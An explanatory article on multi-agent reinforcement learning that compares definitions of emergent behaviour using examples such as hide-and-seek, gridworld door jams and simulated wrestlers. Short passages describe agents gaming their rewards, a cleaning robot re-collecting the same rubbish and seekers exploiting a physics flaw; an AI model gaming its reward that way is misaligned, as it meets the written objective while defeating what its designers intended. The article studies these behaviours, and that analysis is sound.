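# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what counts as emergence, and what has been observed

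## Learning agents that share an environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which two or more programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment, each from its own numerical rewards. The field takes its learning algorithms from single-agent reinforcement learning and much of its vocabulary from game theory. Its most famous results are in games such as Go, poker and StarCraft. Researchers have also seen agents learn skills they were not directly rewarded for, such as keeping their balance against a push or building a shelter, and they call such behaviour emergent. Most of the concepts needed to understand these cases also apply to a single agent.

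### One agent in a maze

A program that steers a simulated robot through a maze is an *agent*, and the maze, including the robot's body, is its *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the contents of the cell in front of the robot, and outputs an *action*, which is to move forward, turn left or turn right. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that in this maze is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. An observation usually contains much less information than the full state. A door straight ahead could be any of a dozen doors, each requiring a different action, so many agents keep a memory of what they have observed and done.

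The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action, and the program draws one action according to those probabilities. When researchers write that an agent "chooses" an action, they mean only that the program drew it in this way.

Learning adjusts the network's parameters so that the policy earns more. "More" needs a definition, because a reward may arrive long after the action that made it possible. The usual measure is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, each shrunk according to its delay:

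G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked example that fits the maze. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁵, about 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. The shorter route has the higher return even though the reward itself does not depend on speed. With γ = 0.5, an exit 15 steps away is worth about 0.00003, so almost any small reward nearby outweighs it.

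Actor-critic methods, a common family of algorithms, use two networks to adjust an agent's policy from reward alone. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return from the current situation. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the new situation and compares the sum with the critic's earlier estimate. It then changes the actor slightly, making the action more likely next time if the sum is higher and less likely if it is lower.

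### A second agent in the maze

With another robot in the maze, the standard description is a *Markov game*, or stochastic game, an idea that goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953 and that Michael Littman brought into reinforcement learning in 1994. It consists of:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of n agents, each with its own set of actions;
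- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s;
- one reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i.

*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes each state of a Markov game as a table of payoffs in which every agent picks a row or column at the same moment. The agents' combined choice determines what each of them receives, and the transition function then determines which table comes next. If the agents observe only part of the state, the game is a partially observable Markov game. With a single agent that observes everything, the game reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem.

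The transition function and all the reward functions take the *joint* action as input. For example, whether moving forward takes one robot through a doorway can depend on what the other robot just did.

Agents' incentives to help or hinder one another depend on how their reward functions relate. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, expresses these relations as constraints. Rewards are *shared* when R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, so, for example, two robots both receive 1 as soon as either reaches the exit. Rewards are *opposed*, or zero-sum, when they always add up to zero, so the first robot out receives 1 and the other −1. In a *mixed-motive* game, no constraint applies. For example, each robot might earn 1 for its own exit but have to leave through a doorway that admits one at a time. Both do better by taking turns than by jamming the door, and each does slightly better by going first.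 Team sports combine shared rewards within a team with opposed rewards between teams.

Shared rewards make learning easier in one respect, because no agent can gain at another's expense. But a team reward doesn't show whose actions produced it, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment. If one robot finds the exit and the team reward is 1, a robot that stood still all episode receives the same 1 as the robot that found the exit.

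The textbook mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners, in separate cells, can each stay silent or implicate the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both talk, each serves three. If only one talks, he goes free and the silent one serves five. Each prisoner does better by talking, whatever the other does, because his sentence falls from one year to none or from five years to three. So both talk and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. Chelărescu concentrates on mixed-motive games because they leave more room for deception than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones, and because they had been studied less.

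### Why the environment will not hold still

From one agent's perspective, the other agents are part of the environment, and they are learning too. Suppose two robots, A and B, share a doorway, and neither gets through if both step towards it at once. Early in training, B heads for the doorway on 20% of the steps when A does, so A's "forward" action succeeds 80% of the time and A's policy comes to favour it. Then B's policy improves, and B heads for the doorway on 90% of those steps, so A's "forward" succeeds only 10% of the time. The doorway rule hasn't changed, but A's policy was trained on success rates that no longer hold.

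In symbols, the transition function that agent i in effect faces is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do and the product multiplies the probabilities that their policies πⱼ give to those actions. T is fixed. The πⱼ change with every round of learning, so Tᵢ changes as well. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

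The simplest response is to ignore the problem and give each agent an ordinary single-agent algorithm, which is called independent learning. Chelărescu notes that this can work in practice but has no guarantees, and that learning may become unstable or fail altogether. Even in a game with two players and two actions each, if both players follow the gradient of their own reward in very small steps, their policies may circle forever. If the policies do settle, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, they settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is for both prisoners to confess, although both would do better if they stayed silent.

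A common remedy is to give the learning algorithm more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. In *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), the critic may receive the observations and actions of all agents, or even the full state, while each actor receives only its agent's observations. If the critic's input includes agent B's step towards the doorway, its estimate can distinguish a bad move by agent A from a good move that B blocked. Only the actors produce actions, so researchers can discard the critic when training ends.

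Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (CTDE), places CTDE between fully separate learning and a single controller for all agents. A single controller becomes unwieldy because joint actions multiply, so four agents with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions. CTDE is the most common of these approaches, although Amato adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. It fits shared rewards most naturally but can also be used in competitive and mixed games. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also ranks CTDE as the dominant approach to coordination, and notes that it requires central infrastructure during training, which some real settings cannot provide.

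Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), no common controller directs the agents after training, so any coordination has to come from each policy acting on its own observations. But training used information that the agents themselves never had. Teamwork under CTDE is therefore weak evidence that agents learning separately would have learned the same behaviour.

### Practising against oneself

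An agent learning a game with opposed rewards needs an opponent. If the opponent is too weak, the agent soon wins whatever it does, and if the opponent is too strong, the agent always loses, so in both cases no action earns more than any other. *Self-play* avoids both problems. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. In chess, one network can play both sides if the program swaps the two players' pieces in its input before each move. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that such an opponent is always at about the right level. They trace the approach back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s that could compete with human experts.

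Self-play can cycle through strategies without improving overall, a well-known failure that occurs even in rock-paper-scissors. If the current policy favours rock, learning moves towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock, with each new policy beating the one before it. Game theorists call a game non-transitive when strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, but with hidden information, as in poker, or rewards that are not strictly opposed, it can cycle and leave policies that an opponent can easily exploit.

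As a policy learns, it can forget how to beat earlier opponents. The usual protection is to keep old policies and train against them, which exposes the forgetting. In the general scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, the algorithm keeps a population of policies, trains a new one against opponents drawn from that population, adds the result, and then recalculates how often to draw each member.

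### Problems that learners set one another

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks, usually arranged by a researcher so that each prepares the learner for the next. Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, introduced the word *autocurriculum* for a sequence that the learners generate themselves. Their practical worry was what they named the "problem problem": an agent in a fixed environment stops improving once it has mastered it, and people cannot design new environments fast enough.

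When player two changes strategy in a two-player game with opposed rewards, player one's old policy earns less than it did, and some other policy would earn more. Leibo and colleagues call such a shift in the relative value of policies a challenge. Ordinary learning moves player one towards the better policy, which then lowers the value of player two's policy. Neither player has to explore on purpose, because even an agent that always follows its current best policy ends up in new situations when the other agent changes what that policy leads to.

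In a simulated world with bodies and objects, each side has to learn both a strategy and the movements that carry it out. To block a door, for example, an agent must find a box, push it and stop in the right place, all through elementary movements. A change of strategy on one side can therefore leave the other side with a long motor-control problem to solve. The standard example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), where hiders and seekers repeatedly defeated each other's tactics.

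Cooperation, like competition, can produce a sequence of problems in which solving one creates the next. When a group shares a resource, each member gains by taking a little more, until the resource collapses. The group can solve this by penalising members who take too much, but those who impose the penalties lose something by doing so, and each member gains by leaving it to the others.

It is uncertain how far autocurricula can lead. The 2019 manifesto by Leibo and colleagues reports no new experiment. It argues from evolutionary biology and earlier experiments, several by its own authors, and leaves open whether autocurricula can produce diverse enough challenges. An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same few challenges forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues expect more from games with a very large space of strategies, citing Go and chess, where self-play kept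 producing new ways to play.

### What the reward leaves out

Go also shows how indirectly a reward can determine the behaviour that earns it. Leibo and colleagues begin with a solitary version in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge with 72 stones, which enclose the remaining 289 points, and the player then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the game into Go. Black's goal is the same, but lining the edge no longer works because white's stones and the areas they enclose are barriers.

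AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by self-play from a reward for winning. During training it discovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that human experts had worked out over generations, and it later dropped some of them in favour of other variations. The reward did not specify any of these sequences. They helped the program win because of how its opponent played, and they stayed in the policy only as long as they helped.

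Even with a single agent, the reward does not specify the behaviour. A reward of 1 at the exit of a maze does not include the left turn at the third door. But a designer could study the maze and work out which turns lead to the exit, and that answer would stay correct. With several learners, the best actions for one agent depend on the policies of the others, which do not yet exist when the designer writes the reward and which change during training. In Go, for example, someone who knew only black's goal could not predict whether black would line the edge with stones or play joseki, the standard corner sequences.

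## What counts as emergent behaviour

Most MARL researchers would call AlphaGo Zero's joseki emergent because the program learned them although neither its reward nor its code contained them. Others reserve the word for behaviour that surprises people who know a system's design, or for properties that a group has and its members lack. In 2024 researchers based mainly in Munich expressed this last definition as a formula. These definitions lead to different answers even in ordinary cases, such as a simulated robot that keeps its balance. The strength of a claim of "emergent teamwork" therefore depends on which definition is meant.

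### Learned, though nobody specified it

Most MARL papers use "emergent behaviour" to mean behaviour that appears in training though no reward or rule specifies it, often without defining the term. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports "learned emergent behaviors" among simulated pursuers that chase an evader. Groups of three tended to split up, push the evader towards a wall and then block its escape on both sides. Groups of eight tended to form a circle around it and approach from all directions.

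Whether splitting up is emergent in this working sense depends on what the pursuers are rewarded for. If they are rewarded only for the capture, the tactic is not part of the reward, but if they are also rewarded for spreading out around the evader, the reward already includes much of the tactic. A reader can check this by looking at the reward function, which is the main advantage of the working sense over the other meanings.

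Taken literally, though, the working sense covers nearly everything a trained network does. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, accepts this and writes that in self-play "every decision is an emergent behavior". Grupen's example is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which many viewers at first took for a mistake. But if every decision is emergent, the term doesn't distinguish Move 37 from AlphaGo's earlier moves in the game.

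The problem arises from learning itself, because a learned policy always contains something its designer did not specify. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* that anyone who could fully specify the behaviour they wanted could use that specification as the program. People turn to learning when they cannot write such a specification.

Two restrictions make the working sense more useful. The behaviour has to be a recurring pattern that someone can describe, so a single step to the left does not qualify. The description also has to go beyond what the agent is rewarded for. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, learning to reach it is not emergent. Winning at Go is excluded for the same reason, but joseki (standard sequences of corner moves) count as emergent because the agent is rewarded only for winning.

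Training data can also specify behaviour. A network trained to copy recorded human games will play human openings because they are in the records. Other cases are a matter of degree, because designers often add small rewards for progress towards a goal. If simulated footballers get a small reward for approaching the ball, that reward specifies crowding around the ball more directly than it specifies passing.

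Even in this narrower sense, "emergent" describes only where a behaviour came from. An emergent behaviour may be clumsy, may not have needed a second agent, and may disappear in a slightly different environment.

### Surprise to someone who knows the design

By the late 1990s the word had become controversial in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in programs, robots and other artificial systems. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that researchers who saw a society of agents do something surprising might record it as emergent and move on without looking for the cause. They proposed a test, which they also set out in a 1999 article called *Design, Observation, Surprise!*. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

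- A designer has built it by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L₁.
- An observer who knows this design fully describes what the running system does as a whole, in a different language, L₂.
- The causal link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant, a simple program on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. The ant moves one cell at a time. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely, which few people would expect from reading the two rules.

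A mobile robot that follows walls fails the test. It has one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, and running both makes it follow walls. Luc Steels had called this behaviour emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses its constant distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two routines can easily work out the result.

For a MARL experiment, L₁ would include the observations, actions, rewards and learning algorithm, and L₂ would include words such as "shelter" and "ambush". The test is stricter than the working sense because the observer must also find it hard to get from the first description to the second.

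Surprise is a difficult criterion because it fades. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a program in which simulated birds follow three rules: they avoid crowding their neighbours, match their neighbours' average heading, and move towards their neighbours' average position. The resulting flock parts around an obstacle and reunites behind it. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence at the time. They add that one could now say it fails, even though the birds behave as before, because wide use in computer graphics has made the technique familiar. They accept that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is. Since people are easily surprised, Ronald and colleagues would give little weight to a first reaction and judge by how hard it is to close the gap between L₁ and L₂.

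Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, give a better answer. They imagine an engineer who uses an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a design by repeated variation and selection, to produce a robot that clears rubbish from office floors. The robot removes 72% of the items it finds, and the client is delighted. But the engineer cannot fully explain its strange routes in terms of sensors, motors and control algorithms, and can only adapt it to a new location by running the evolution again. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the engineer expects the method to work but can't fully explain how the resulting robot does its job.

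So surprise can last as long as nobody can explain the system, which is common with neural networks. But this makes the test much easier to pass. Ronald and Sipper also call ordinary neural-network classifiers emergent, such as programs that read handwriting, because an observer cannot fully explain how they deal with new inputs. By that standard nearly every trained network is emergent, and the test does not distinguish two agents building a shelter from a program reading a postcode correctly.

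Ronald and Sipper also concede that a process becomes less emergent as engineers gain experience with it. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent under their test therefore depends on who observes it and what they can explain at the time. This would be easier to check if researchers wrote down their expectations before running the experiment, a variant of the test that Ronald and colleagues mention.

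### A whole and its parts

The oldest of these meanings comes from philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of British thinkers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries made emergence central to the question of whether life, mind and chemical bonding have a physical explanation. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attempts to measure emergence, uses a modern version of the idea, in which a large-scale property is emergent when the properties of individual components cannot by themselves account for it. The shape of a flock, for example, is not a property of any single bird.

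In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly* emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He calls it *weakly* emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles.

Nothing agents do in a simulation is strongly emergent, because the code, the network parameters and the random numbers together determine every action. The computer derives the behaviour from them each time it runs the program.

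Chalmers's weak emergence, like the surprise test, depends on what someone expects. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a version meant to avoid this. In his account, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the system's starting state and rules is to simulate the system. The position of an ideal pendulum an hour from now is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it directly. But the only known way to find out what strategy two networks will have after a million games of self-play is to run the games. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau named connectionist modelling, which uses neural networks, as one of the fields where weak emergence was commonplace.

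Bedau distinguishes weak emergence from both strong and nominal emergence. Nominal emergence requires only that the whole has a kind of property that no part could have, such as the circular shape formed by a set of points.

Critics doubt that Bedau's definition makes emergence independent of the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, raised by the philosopher Jessica Wilson among others, that our inability to derive a property without simulation reflects the limits of our knowledge and not a fact about the system. The two are hard to tell apart in trained networks, because a way to derive the property without simulation may exist even if nobody has found it.

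In some early notes, Chalmers suggested another way to narrow the idea, limiting emergence to complex, interesting function that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. COBOL programs don't qualify, because a programmer arranged their simple circuits in a complex way. Neural networks seem to qualify, because they behave in complex ways even though both their units and the organisation of those units seem simple. This definition is close to the working sense, since both exclude complexity that a designer put in by hand.

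Jochen Fromm, whose classification Altmann and colleagues adopt, sorts emergence by the feedback that produces it:

- Type I, simple or nominal emergence, has no feedback from the whole to its parts. The pressure of a gas is an example.
- Type II, weak emergence, involves simple positive or negative feedback, as when ants coordinate their foraging or a stock market forms a bubble.
- Type III, multiple emergence, involves many kinds of feedback. An example is cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
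- Type IV, strong emergence, arises across several levels from an enormous variety of possible states, as with the origin of life or of culture.

Fromm's "strong" emergence, unlike Chalmers's, does not require that deduction be impossible in principle. Altmann and colleagues describe types I and II as predictable in principle and type III as unpredictable. Agents that learn together fit type III best, since each agent's policy affects the rewards that shape the other agents' policies, which in turn affect the first.

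Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, give a MARL example of a property that only a group can have. They trained three agents to push a box together through a space with obstacles, and calculated how strongly each agent's actions depended on the states of the other two. The dependence was unequal, so the agents formed a hierarchy of influence. The training runs differed in the random starting values of the networks. In some runs one agent had the most influence throughout, and in others the most influential agent changed between phases of the task.

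The hierarchy is a property of the group, because a single agent cannot have a place in a hierarchy on its own. It is also emergent in the working sense, because Chen and colleagues set a joint objective but no rule assigning leaders. But influence here means only that the other agents' actions vary with an agent's state, so an agent could score highly because it is in the others' way.

### Two agents at a door

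Altmann and colleagues make the comparison between a whole and its parts precise. Let πᵢ be the policy of agent i, and let π be the joint policy, meaning all the policies acting together. A *specification* F is a condition that behaviour either meets or fails, such as "every agent present reaches its target". The system has an emergent property if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ),

where ∧ means "and". The left side is true if the agents meet the specification together. The right side is true if every agent meets it alone.

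One of their examples is a small grid with two rooms joined by a narrow door. The two agents start in different rooms, equally far from the door, and each has a target in the other room. An agent gets a reward of −1 for every step and 50 for reaching its target. It observes its own position and its target's position but not the other agent.

1. Agent 1, alone in the grid, takes the shortest path through the door and reaches its target. F(π₁) is true.
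2. Agent 2 does the same from the other side, so F(π₂) is true, and so is the right side of the formula.
3. With both agents in the grid, they arrive at the door at the same moment and block each other. Neither can get through, and the program stops the episode after 30 steps. F(π) is false.

The two sides differ, so the blocking is emergent. It also lowers reward. An agent stuck until the end gets −30, while one that reached its target in 11 steps would get 50 − 11 = 39.

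The formula also covers success. If a box is too heavy for one agent but two can move it, then "the box reaches the goal" is false for each agent alone and true for the pair, so moving the box is also emergent. But because each side of the formula can only be true or false, it can miss problems that arise between agents. Suppose agent 1 gets lost even when it is alone. The right side is then false, and if the pair also jams the door, the left side is false too. The jam therefore doesn't count as emergent, although it is the same as before.

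Altmann and colleagues conclude that nobody could derive an emergent property from the individual policies alone, and they place their examples in Fromm's type III partly because that type is unpredictable. The two-room example doesn't support this very well, because anyone who knows the layout and the two shortest paths can see that the agents will meet at the door. The blocking satisfies the formula but would probably fail the surprise test, for the same reason as the wall-following robot.

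The experiment also differs considerably from usual MARL, because Altmann and colleagues trained the agents separately and then put them in the same grid, as might happen with industrial robots from different manufacturers. Agents that trained together would encounter the jam during training, and a policy that avoided it would receive more reward. Altmann and colleagues broke the jam by giving one agent an extra target, which sent it on a detour before it approached the door. Both agents then got through, in 13 steps on average, although training had succeeded in only six of ten runs. Planning programs that computed their routes without any learning also blocked each other, so the task description caused the jam, not something peculiar to neural networks.

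The formula tests each part by running it alone. Removing one agent from the group instead can give a different answer. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that crosses the path of several pedestrians in a grid. The robot and one pedestrian both cut off the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have cut off those moves, so a measure that removes one agent at a time assigns no influence to either. A measure that removes both together counts two moves cut off.

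Either the robot or the first pedestrian could have cut off the moves alone, so this is a case of two sufficient causes rather than an effect that only the group has. Researchers who test for group behaviour only by removing agents one at a time could mistake it for emergence.

### What the designer wrote and what the designer wanted

Altmann and colleagues also give a second account of emergence, which compares two different specifications. The intended specification, F\*, is what the designer wants from the whole system. Individual agents can't usually learn from F\* directly, because they observe only part of the environment and because nobody can work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each agent. The designer therefore writes a local specification F̂ᵢ for each agent, through its rewards and observations. Emergence occurs when the agents together meet everything the designer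 wrote but not what the designer wanted:

F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ is true, while F\* is false.

A second gridworld shows how this happens. The designer wants two agents to collect five coins in as few steps as possible. Each agent's local task is to take a short route to the nearest remaining coin. Both head for the coin at the bottom right. Agent 2 gets there first because agent 1 needs four more steps, and by the time agent 1 arrives, agent 2 is on its way to the next coin. Agent 1 keeps trailing behind, and agent 2 collects all five coins in 20 steps. Each agent meets its local specification, but the specifications are at fault because neither mentions the other agent.

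Altmann and colleagues' remedy for the learning agents made a coin count as further away if the other agent was on the path to it. Agent 1 then went up and collected two coins while agent 2 collected the other three. They also tried 20 random arrangements of between 2 and 12 coins. The trailing behaviour appeared in 15 of them, and the remedies reduced the average number of steps by at least four.

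This second account excludes ordinary training failures. An agent that never learns to walk to a coin misses its local specification, so the condition for emergence doesn't hold. The account also excludes beneficial surprises. If two agents invent a useful way of sharing work that nobody wrote down, they have met F\*, so their invention is not emergent under this account, although it is in the working sense.

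The second account, read strictly, also applies to a system with one agent. A cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up might learn to empty its bin and pick up the same rubbish again. This behaviour meets the written specification but not the intended one, and researchers usually call it reward hacking. Altmann and colleagues mean something narrower, because they trace emergence to the step where a designer divides one goal among several agents, but their condition doesn't require that step.

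### Four behaviours compared

The table applies each meaning to four behaviours: hiders building shelters in the hide-and-seek game of *Emergent Tool Use from Multiagent Autocurricula*, a seeker exploiting a flaw in that game's simulated physics, a program playing a chess opening it learned by self-play, and a single simulated walker balancing.

| Meaning of "emergent" | Shelter | Physics flaw | Chess opening | Balancing |
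|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, though no reward or rule specifies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the reward names staying upright |
| Surprising to an observer who knows the design | Yes, at first | Yes, until someone explains the flaw | Perhaps | Hardly |
| A property of the group that no member has | Only if building takes several agents | No, if one agent can do it | Yes, since both players make the moves | No |
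| Joint verdict differs from the single verdicts | Depends on what each hider can do alone | No, if every agent can do it alone | Hard to apply | No |
| Written specification met, intended one missed | No | Yes, if the designer wanted realistic physics | No | No |

The hiders earned reward for staying out of the seekers' sight and nothing for moving boxes, so shelters are emergent in the working sense. Under the formula, the answer depends on what each hider can do alone. If F is "a closed shelter stands before the seekers start to search", the shelter is emergent when the job takes two hiders and not emergent when each can build one alone. If only hider 1 can build one alone, the right side of the formula is false, because it requires both hiders to succeed alone. The formula then classes the pair's shelter as emergent even if hider 2 did nothing. To establish teamwork, a researcher would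 also have to show that hider 2's actions made a difference.

The physics flaw let seekers move while standing on top of a box, which the researchers who built the game call box surfing. A seeker can do this without a partner, so it isn't a group property. It is the clearest case of emergence in the table on Altmann and colleagues' second account, because it satisfies the reward as written but breaks a rule the designer thought the physics engine would enforce. But someone who set up the game to see what agents would discover might be pleased with box surfing, in which case it wouldn't go against their intentions.

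Whether the chess opening counts as emergent depends largely on what the observer finds surprising. A chess player would recognise a standard opening, but could still be surprised that a program found it without human games to copy. The formula breaks down because a single chess policy cannot play a game by itself. F(π₁) is neither true nor false without an opponent, and adding one means the policy is no longer being evaluated alone.

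Whether the walker's balance is emergent depends on what we count as its parts. If the walker earns reward only for the distance it covers, it has to learn to stay upright, because it makes no progress after a fall. If the only part is the single agent, the formula compares F(π₁) with itself, so there can be no difference. But if the parts are the walker's joints and limbs, balance is a property of the whole body that a knee cannot have, which makes it nominally emergent in Bedau's sense. Altmann and colleagues mention that one could treat the environment as another agent, which would give the formula a second part, but it is unclear what it would mean for the environment alone to stay upright.

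All four behaviours may be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since nobody knows how to derive them without running the training, so his definition doesn't help to tell them apart. The working sense doesn't either, but it is a reasonable minimum requirement because researchers can check it against the reward function and the code. Claims that a behaviour is surprising or belongs to the group need further evidence, such as a prediction recorded beforehand or a comparison with agents acting alone.

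### Behaviour towards objects and behaviour towards agents

Emergent behaviours also differ in whether they involve other agents. A *physical* behaviour, such as balancing or climbing a ramp, can be described in terms of the agent's own body and the objects around it. An *interpersonal* behaviour, such as hiding or pursuit, can be described only by reference to another agent. This is a working distinction, not an established classification in the field, but it is useful because the two kinds call for different evidence. A researcher can show that an agent balances by examining its body, but has to establish what another agent can see to show that it hides.

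One way to apply the distinction is to imagine a recording of an episode with all the other agents erased. If a viewer could still recognise the behaviour, it is physical. For example, a viewer could still see that a walker recovering from a stumble was keeping its balance, but could not recognise an ambush without its target, because the remaining agents would seem to be just standing around.

The test depends on how a behaviour is described, not on what caused it. A simulated wrestler may learn a wide, low stance only because opponents keep pushing it. The stance still counts as physical, because a viewer could recognise it without seeing the opponent, and the agent might have learned the same stance in a strong wind. Researchers would have to train the agent without an opponent to find out whether the opponent was necessary.

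Building a shelter against a pursuer combines physical and interpersonal behaviour. Pushing boxes into gaps until the room is closed is physical, because a viewer would still see it if the seekers were erased. Hiding in the room is interpersonal, because the room is a shelter only if it protects someone from something. The timing is also interpersonal if the hiders close the room only when a seeker is near. If they close it in the same way when there is no seeker, the building may have become a routine that no longer depends on a pursuer, even though pursuers caused the agents to learn it.

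Actions in joint work can similarly be physical or interpersonal. Pushing a box is physical, and waiting to push until a partner is in position is interpersonal. In the two-room grid, each agent just keeps stepping towards the door, but any description of the jam has to mention both agents. The jam is therefore interpersonal even though neither agent can observe the other, so an interpersonal description doesn't imply that an agent has any information about the agent it affects.

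The coin gridworld is a harder case because agent 1 appears to pursue agent 2. It follows agent 2 from coin to coin, which Altmann and colleagues call chasing, but it observes only its own position and that of the nearest remaining coin. If agent 2 were erased, a viewer would see agent 1 walk towards a coin and, when that coin disappeared, turn towards the next. Agent 1's behaviour is physical because "it goes to the nearest remaining coin" describes everything it does. The behaviour looks like a chase because agent 2 takes the same coins first.

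## Balancing, blocking and tackling in simulated wrestlers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated bodies in wrestling and three other contests. Each wrestler had to stay upright against an opponent rewarded for knocking it over. They reported that the agents learned to block, duck, tackle and kick, and that a trained wrestler kept its balance in wind, which it had not encountered in training. It is harder to establish how much the opponents contributed to each skill, especially balance, which a simulated walker can learn alone.

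Before this work, in 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control circuits of virtual creatures by pairing them off in contests for a cube. Creatures left more offspring if they ended close to the cube with their rival far from it. Some pushed the rival away, while others covered the cube or batted it aside and caught it. Most behaved in much the same way whatever the rival did. Taylor and Massey report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that several researchers later replicated or extended Sims's results on ordinary PCs.

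### Four contests

Bansal and colleagues used reinforcement learning and left the bodies fixed. The "ant" has four legs and 8 powered joints, and the humanoid has 17 powered joints. At every time step the policy controls all of these joints, so no single action amounts to a step or a tackle. An agent observes its own joints and the forces of contact on its body, along with its opponent's position and joint angles. There are four contests, all one against one:

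- In *Run to Goal*, two agents start face to face, and each has a goal behind the other. The first to arrive gets +1000 and the other −1000. If neither arrives, both get −1000.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner gets +1000 for reaching its goal and −1000 for failing. The blocker gets −1000 if the runner arrives, +1000 if the runner fails and the blocker is standing at the end, and 0 if the runner fails but the blocker has fallen.
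- In *Sumo*, an agent gets +1000 for knocking the other down or pushing it out of a round ring, and the loser gets −1000. A draw costs both agents 1000.
- In *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shoot-out, the winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000. A successful goalkeeper gets another 500 if it touched the ball and another 500 if it is still standing.

These rewards encourage some of the resulting behaviour more directly than "win or lose" suggests. The blocker and the goalkeeper both earn more if they are still standing at the end, and a sumo wrestler loses if it falls. The goalkeeper also gets a reward of 500 for touching the ball, which partly explains why it blocks shots with its arms and legs. Bansal and colleagues added the goalkeeper's bonuses for standing and touching the ball because they made its defending look more realistic.

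### From standing to winning

An untrained humanoid moves its joints at random and falls over, so it almost never wins and the contest reward gives it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with an *exploration reward*, given at every step for basic movements. A humanoid in the sumo ring got +5 for each step its body was at least 1 unit above the ground and −5 for each step it was lower. It also received small penalties for distance from the centre of the ring, effort and hard impacts.

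They then phased this reward out, which is called annealing. The reward at step t of a contest that ends at step T is

rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R if t = T, and rₜ = αsₜ otherwise,

where sₜ is the exploration reward and R is the result of the contest. The weight α falls steadily to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1000 in *Kick and Defend*. When α is 0.5, for example, standing is worth 2.5 per step and a win is worth 500. In a typical run the exploration reward lasted for 10–15% of training, and after that only the contest counted.

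To find out what annealing contributed, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the exploration reward throughout, on top of the contest reward. These agents lost clearly to those trained with annealing in both sumo and the shoot-out. The wrestlers only stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeepers learned to stand but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal without kicking it.

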